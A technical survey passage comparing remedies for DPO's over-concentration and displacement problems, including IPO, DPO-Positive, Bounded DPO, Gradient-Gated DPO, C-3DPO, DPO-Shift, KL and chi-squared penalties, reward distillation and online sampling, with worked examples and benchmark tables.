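The DPO loss sets no upper limit on the margin, and it does not determine how probable the two responses in a pair are. Most remedies limit the margin, the probability of one or both responses, or the policy's distance from the reference. Others keep the loss and change the data. Several remedies stop displacement by raising the probability of preferred responses, which can make over-concentration worse.

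### A finite target for the margin

IPO's squared loss pulls every pair's margin towards the same target, 1/(2τ). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces this to IPO's objective, which is to maximise how often the policy's responses beat responses from a fixed distribution, minus τ times the reverse KL from the reference. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of that response's average win rate divided by τ, then normalises. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so under this policy two log-ratios differ by at most 1/τ, or 10 at τ = 0.1. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound and can outweigh the KL term, which is why *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes IPO as resolving over-optimisation.

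*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that IPO can avoid the certainty that DPO reached in the toy problem where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. The result depends heavily on τ. With a uniform reference, IPO's optimum puts 96% of the probability on a when τ = 0.1 and 45% when τ = 1.

The margin can have a finite target without IPO's squared loss. Asadi and colleagues show that IPO amounts to using soft labels that give y_w a 0.62 probability of being the winner. With the same labels and β at 0.1, DPO's own loss is lowest at a margin of 5, which is also IPO's target at τ = 0.1.

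Giving every pair the same target margin, as IPO does, is crude. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 30 nats, a target of 5 leaves the policy favouring it by 25, even when IPO fits the pair perfectly. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), IPO can rank every pair correctly only if the target is large enough to overcome this bias in all of them. Fisch and colleagues point out that extra evidence for a preference can also reduce the margin IPO learns for it. If the data contain only a beating b and b beating c, IPO at τ = 0.1 separates a from c by 10 nats. Adding a comparison in which a beats c should increase confidence in a, but it shrinks the separation to 6.67, because the new pair also has a target of 5.

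*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO does not keep either response near its reference probability, so displacement is also possible under IPO. In the Pythia-410M runs by Mouiche and Bahi, preferred responses lost much less probability under IPO than under DPO. But the margin also grew less, by 8.48 instead of 14.45, so some of the improvement may come from a smaller change overall.

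### Keeping the preferred response probable

A direct way to counter displacement is to add the SFT loss on the preferred response:

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_w|x)

*Rethinking DPO* credits this likelihood term to several papers from 2024, including the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4. Meta also used one for Llama 3. The term separates policies that have the same DPO loss. In the example by Asadi and colleagues, one such policy gives y_w a probability of 0.4 and another gives it 0.004. Adding the term with α = 1 makes the second policy's total loss 4.6 higher than the first's.

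The same term can increase over-concentration, because minimizing it pushes the probability of y_w toward 1, however large the margin already is. It trains the model to imitate y_w even if both responses are poor, since a comparison shows only that y_w is better than y_l. It acts most strongly on improbable tokens in y_w, and continues to raise their probability after DPO's weight w has shrunk. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, it pushes y_w up 20 times as hard as DPO does at the start of training, and 84 times as hard at a margin of 20.

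*Rethinking DPO* shows this with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. With α at 1, the added term drove the probability of preferred responses towards 100%, and the policy ended far from the reference. Any likelihood loss would probably cause memorisation after so many passes, so the effect should be milder in an ordinary run. Choosing α is still difficult. In the paper's plots of the loss for a single pair, values of 0.1 or less hardly changed DPO's behaviour, while 10 pulled the policy far from the reference.

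DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference. It replaces the margin with

margin − λ · max(0, −log-ratio of y_w)

The displaced pair from the derivation of DPO has log-ratios of −5 for y_w and −25 for y_l. Its DPO loss is 0.127, well below the starting value of 0.693. With λ at 5, the penalty is 25, which reduces the margin from 20 to −5 and raises the loss to 0.974. Gradient descent then pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up six times as hard as it pushes that of the rejected one down.

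A large enough fall in the rejected response's log-ratio can still offset DPO-Positive's penalty. If that log-ratio drops to −55, the loss is only 0.079, although the preferred response is no more likely than before. In a toy problem with four prompts and four responses each, *Rethinking DPO* found that DPO-Positive, like DPO, failed to suppress some unseen responses. On one prompt, DPO-Positive left the preferred response almost exactly as likely as under the reference. Once the preferred response is more likely than under the reference, DPO-Positive is identical to DPO, so it does nothing about over-concentration.

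### Limiting the fall of the rejected response

*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's. The margin becomes

log-ratio of y_w − log[ λ · π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) + 1 − λ ]

The expression in brackets cannot fall below 1 − λ. The value that worked best was λ = 0.5. At that value, however unlikely the rejected response becomes, it can add at most 0.69 nats to the margin. The displaced pair now has a loss of 0.932, so moving there from the reference no longer lowers the loss.

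Under Bounded DPO, if the loss on a single pair never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ times its reference probability. This guarantee does not hold for each pair in a data set, because the average loss can fall while one pair's loss rises. Bounded DPO also makes over-concentration more likely. A margin of 20 requires the preferred response to gain at least 19.3 nats of log-probability, and the paper proves that the only optimum for a single pair gives that response a probability of 1.

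The table compares scores on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO has the highest score in every column, but each score comes from one training run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, which gives its scores a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

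Bounded DPO weakens the push on a rejected response once it has fallen relative to the reference. A response that was already extremely unlikely under the reference still gets a substantial push at the start, and such easy negatives cause the most squeezing. Gradient-Gated DPO, by Mouiche and Bahi, uses the response's current probability instead. Its margin is

log-ratio of y_w − g · log-ratio of y_l, with g = σ(50 · (s − 0.1))

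where s is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gives to the rejected response's tokens. The gate g is 0.99 when s is 0.2, but only 0.08 when s is 0.05. Training treats g as a constant, so the policy cannot lower the loss by changing the gate itself. A second version uses the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, which detects a few very unlikely tokens that an average would hide.

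By shrinking the rejected response's contribution, the gate also indirectly keeps the margin small and the weight w large, so training raises the preferred response's probability for longer. With fixed gate settings, preferred responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two data sets. The largest change was for Pythia-410M on UltraFeedback, where the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 7.33 nats under DPO but rose by 11.82 nats with the gate, a gain so large that it could itself be over-concentration.

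The best evidence for the gate comes from a comparison at equal margins. On HH-RLHF, gated DPO and IPO both raised Pythia-410M's average margin by 8.48, but the log-probability of unrelated responses fell by 1.42 nats with the gate, compared with 7.82 with IPO. The evidence on quality is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, preferred the gated models 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

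Both methods reduce the lowering half of the gradient most when rejected responses have become unlikely, which tends to happen late in training. Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that this half may help with unfamiliar prompts at that stage, so removing too much of it could do harm that these tests would not detect.

### Constraining both responses

C-3DPO, a method by Asadi and colleagues, adds the second equation that DPO lacks for determining the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. It applies an increasing function to each probability and requires the sum of the two results to stay at its value under the reference model. The two probabilities therefore cannot both fall, and at the optimum the preferred response is always more likely than under the reference model and the rejected one less likely.

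The constraint depends on the function chosen. With the logarithm, the two log-ratios must add up to zero, so a margin of 20 means log-ratios of +10 and −10. With the identity function, the two probabilities must keep the same total, so the preferred response can gain only what the rejected one loses. In the earlier example by Asadi and colleagues, where y_w must be 20 times as likely as y_l, each constraint leaves only one solution.

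| Policy | y_w | y_l | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.970 |
| Logarithmic constraint | 0.063 | 0.003 | 0.934 |
| Identity constraint | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.970 |

The identity constraint gives the strictest protection against over-concentration, but it treats long responses unevenly. The preferred response can gain about 10 nats if the rejected response starts out 10 nats more likely, but almost nothing if the rejected response starts out 10 nats less likely. The logarithmic constraint does not depend on which response started out more likely, but it does not limit how the gain is divided among tokens, so one rare token could still supply most of it.

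In practice, Asadi and colleagues add a penalty instead of enforcing the constraint exactly. The squared version of the logarithmic penalty is λ times the square of the sum of the two log-ratios. At their value of λ = 0.0002, the displaced pair gets a penalty of 0.18, more than its DPO loss.

Asadi and colleagues compared four variants of C-3DPO with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 200 UltraFeedback prompts, ten random seeds and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The logarithmic variants did better than the identity variants. They also outscored DPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation that GPT-4 judges. The best models usually raised the probability of some unseen responses, so keeping all probability within the training pairs is not a good goal.

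*DPO-Shift* makes a smaller change, multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f slightly below 1:

log-ratio of y_w − f · log-ratio of y_l

Lowering both log-ratios equally now reduces this margin, but when f is 0.95, lowering both by 20 nats reduces it by only 1. The paper proves that, after one small step, the change in the preferred response's log-probability relative to DPO is proportional to 1 − f and to the inner product of the two responses' gradients. This product is positive when training that raises one response's probability also raises the other's, as it was for 71.4% of UltraFeedback pairs. The same step usually makes the model worse at ranking the pair, so a lower f makes preferred responses more probable but reduces ranking accuracy.

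At f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a typical token had a probability of about 22% instead of 5%. But MT-Bench scores did not improve at this setting.

| Loss | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
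| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

So making preferred responses much more likely did not improve the models' answers. The low scores at f = 0.5 fit the paper's warning that a small factor leads to over-fitting on the preferred answers. Of 16 settings, including some that changed f during training, seven beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen. Comparing the best of 16 runs with a single DPO run would exaggerate the benefit.

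DPO-Shift's effect on displacement also varies. In Mouiche and Bahi's HH-RLHF runs, it reduced the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses only from 11.90 to 10.60 nats. Setting the factor f above 1 is dangerous, since a Llama model trained with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

### Penalising distance from the reference

Fisch and colleagues add γ · KL(π_ref‖π) to the DPO loss. This forward KL also covers responses that appear in no training pair, so it differs between the two policies that had the same DPO loss in the three-response example. It is 1.46 for the policy that mostly produces the preferred response and 5.27 for the one that mostly produces the unseen response.

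The penalty also gives the margin a finite optimum in a simplified version of the problem that Fisch and colleagues solve. But the penalty does little against over-concentration on rare tokens. Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and all other tokens shrink in proportion. The token's log-ratio grows by 6.2, but the forward KL at that position is only 0.69, because it weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability under the reference, which is 0.001 here. The reverse KL would be 2.76.

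#### Copying a reward model

The other method by Fisch and colleagues is distillation, which trains the policy's implicit rewards to match those of a separate reward model. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

[ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β × margin ]²

Here the margin compares y₁ with y₂, and each pair has its own target. At β = 0.1, the target margin is 1 for two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, and 20 for two whose rewards differ by 2. The reward model can be larger than the policy, and developers can compute its scores once before training.

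Distillation stops the margin from growing without limit, but the loss still depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. If the pairs covered every possible response, matching the true reward exactly would yield the RLHF optimum. With ordinary data, both responses in a pair can still lose probability, and a poor reward model can give the policy the wrong targets.

To guard against a poor reward model, Fisch and colleagues also trained five reward models on subsets with different biases. The policy learned from whichever model its implicit rewards matched best, with a forward-KL penalty added. The gains on Anthropic's helpfulness data were small. The ensemble version beat the starting model in 65.8% of comparisons, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 64.2% for DPO. Directly against DPO, the ensemble version won 49.7% of comparisons and lost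 46.9%.

The gains were larger on deliberately biased summarisation data. Fisch and colleagues made training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, then scored the results with a reward model that generally favoured longer summaries. To make the comparison fair, they tried seven values of β for the DPO baseline and seven of τ for the IPO baseline. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both baselines, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best.

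But the ensemble's members differed in exactly the bias the experiment had introduced. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model gave no benefit, so the method may help only when developers already know which bias to expect. DPO with the forward-KL penalty but without distillation did not outperform the distillation methods, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the reward models.

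#### A penalty that grows with the ratio

Chi-squared preference optimization, by Huang and colleagues, replaces DPO's measure of a response's gain, log z, with z + log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the reverse KL penalty in the original objective. For the token that rose from 0.001 to 0.5, the chi-squared divergence is about 125, compared with a reverse KL of 2.76. The method also clips the difference in rewards to a fixed range.

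Giving a large ratio more effect on the loss limits over-concentration because the loss flattens as the gap grows, and a much smaller ratio is now enough to reach the flat part. Suppose β is 0.1 and the rejected response stays at its reference probability. To reach a loss of 0.127, DPO has to make the preferred response 485 million times as likely as it is under the reference model, compared with 18 times for the new function.

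In the four-response example by Huang and colleagues, KL regularisation with a mistaken reward gives a bad response, a₂, 60% of the probability at β = 0.1. The mixed penalty gives a₂ about 3% and raises the average true reward from 0.20 to 0.47. However, the mixed penalty does worse than KL regularisation if the data reveal the true reward. KL regularisation would then give the best response, a₁, 60% of the probability, for an average reward of 0.80, while the mixed penalty would give a₁ only 3%, for an average of 0.50.

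Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the method can fall short of any chosen policy, and the data need to cover only that policy. The bound halves when the number of preference pairs quadruples. The proof assumes that the implicit rewards of any two responses, including unseen ones, differ by a limited amount, and the best β depends on quantities that developers do not know.

The loss does little by itself to prevent displacement. When a response becomes less likely than it was under the reference, z is below 1 and log z dominates. The displaced pair, with log-ratios of −5 and −25, still has a loss of 0.127.

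### New responses from the current policy

A developer can find out whether a response that nobody compared is any good by sampling from the policy and having a judge compare the samples, but not by changing the loss. In the three-response example, the policy that mostly produces the unseen response does so 99% of the time, so that response would appear right away in a new round of comparisons. If the judge preferred one of the other responses, DPO would then lower the unseen response's probability.

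The more concentrated a policy has become, the more useful it is to include responses from other sources in the preference pairs. If this policy wrote both responses in each pair, the two would be identical 98% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from comparing them. If one response came from the policy and the other from the reference model, 89% of pairs would compare the unseen response with one of the other two.

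Even without repeated rounds, pairs written by the starting model tend to cause less squeezing. But they don't always prevent the problem, which still occurred in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where the models had written their own pairs. Filtering by CHES score may still be necessary.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* cites several studies in which repeated rounds of training on new samples outperformed training on a fixed data set. Xu and colleagues found more mixed results, with repeated rounds matching PPO on safety but falling far behind it in coding.

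Training on new samples from the policy can also cause over-concentration. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves this for IPO under certain preference structures. IPO's optimum depends on each response's average win rate, which depends on the responses it is compared with. Suppose A and B are good responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 2 and 1, C is a poor one with a reward of −3, and the reference model gives all three equal probability. If 90% of comparisons are against C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, then A and B have almost the same win rate, and IPO at τ = 0.1 makes A 1.4 times as likely as B. If the policy improves until only 10% of comparisons are against C, IPO makes A 8 times as likely as B, even though the preferences are unchanged.

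DPO avoids this particular effect if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, because the best margin for a pair then depends only on the two rewards. It no longer does if each round's policy becomes the reference for the next. In the earlier example, where 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the first round gives A 98.3% of the probability. The second round adds the same margin again, which raises A to 99.97%.

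The theory in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes two ways such loops fail. When responses have a clear order of quality, the policy can collapse onto the top one. When preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the policy can keep moving among them without settling. Both happen when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy. Mixing in responses from other sources and updating the reference less aggressively can make the process converge. Developers can track entropy and top-ten mass between rounds to help them notice a collapse.

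A systematic error in the judge builds up in the same way. If the judge prefers a long wrong answer to a short correct one 60% of the time, the wrong answer becomes just as dominant after two rounds. More samples cannot correct this bias, because they make the policy fit the judge more closely. Checking some of the new comparisons against human judgements could reveal the bias.

Random errors are less dangerous. Rashidinejad and Tian describe two types of error, and new rounds of comparisons correct chance wins by poor responses more reliably than chance losses by good ones. A poor response that wins becomes more likely, so it soon appears in new comparisons and usually loses. After a good response loses, the policy may rarely write it again.

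### The remedies against each route

| Remedy | Over-concentration | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Stops the runaway margin | Still possible |
| Likelihood term | Can increase it | Counters it if the weight is large enough |
| DPO-Positive | No effect | Penalises it, but a further fall in the rejected response can offset the penalty |
| Bounded DPO | Can increase it | Limits it strongly for a single pair |
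| Gradient-Gated DPO | Can increase it | Reduced it in all eight model and data combinations |
| C-3DPO, logarithmic | Balances the gain against the rejected response's fall, but not across tokens | Penalises it |
| C-3DPO, identity | Caps the preferred response's gain | Penalises it |
| DPO-Shift | Can increase it when the factor is small | Reduces it, by amounts that vary widely |
| Forward-KL penalty | Weak for rare tokens | Penalises losses among the reference's usual responses |
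| Reward distillation | Gives each pair a finite target | Still possible |
| Chi-squared preference optimization | Strongly limits large increases | Little direct effect |
| New samples and repeated rounds | Can increase it, especially with a biased judge | Bring the responses that gained probability before a judge |
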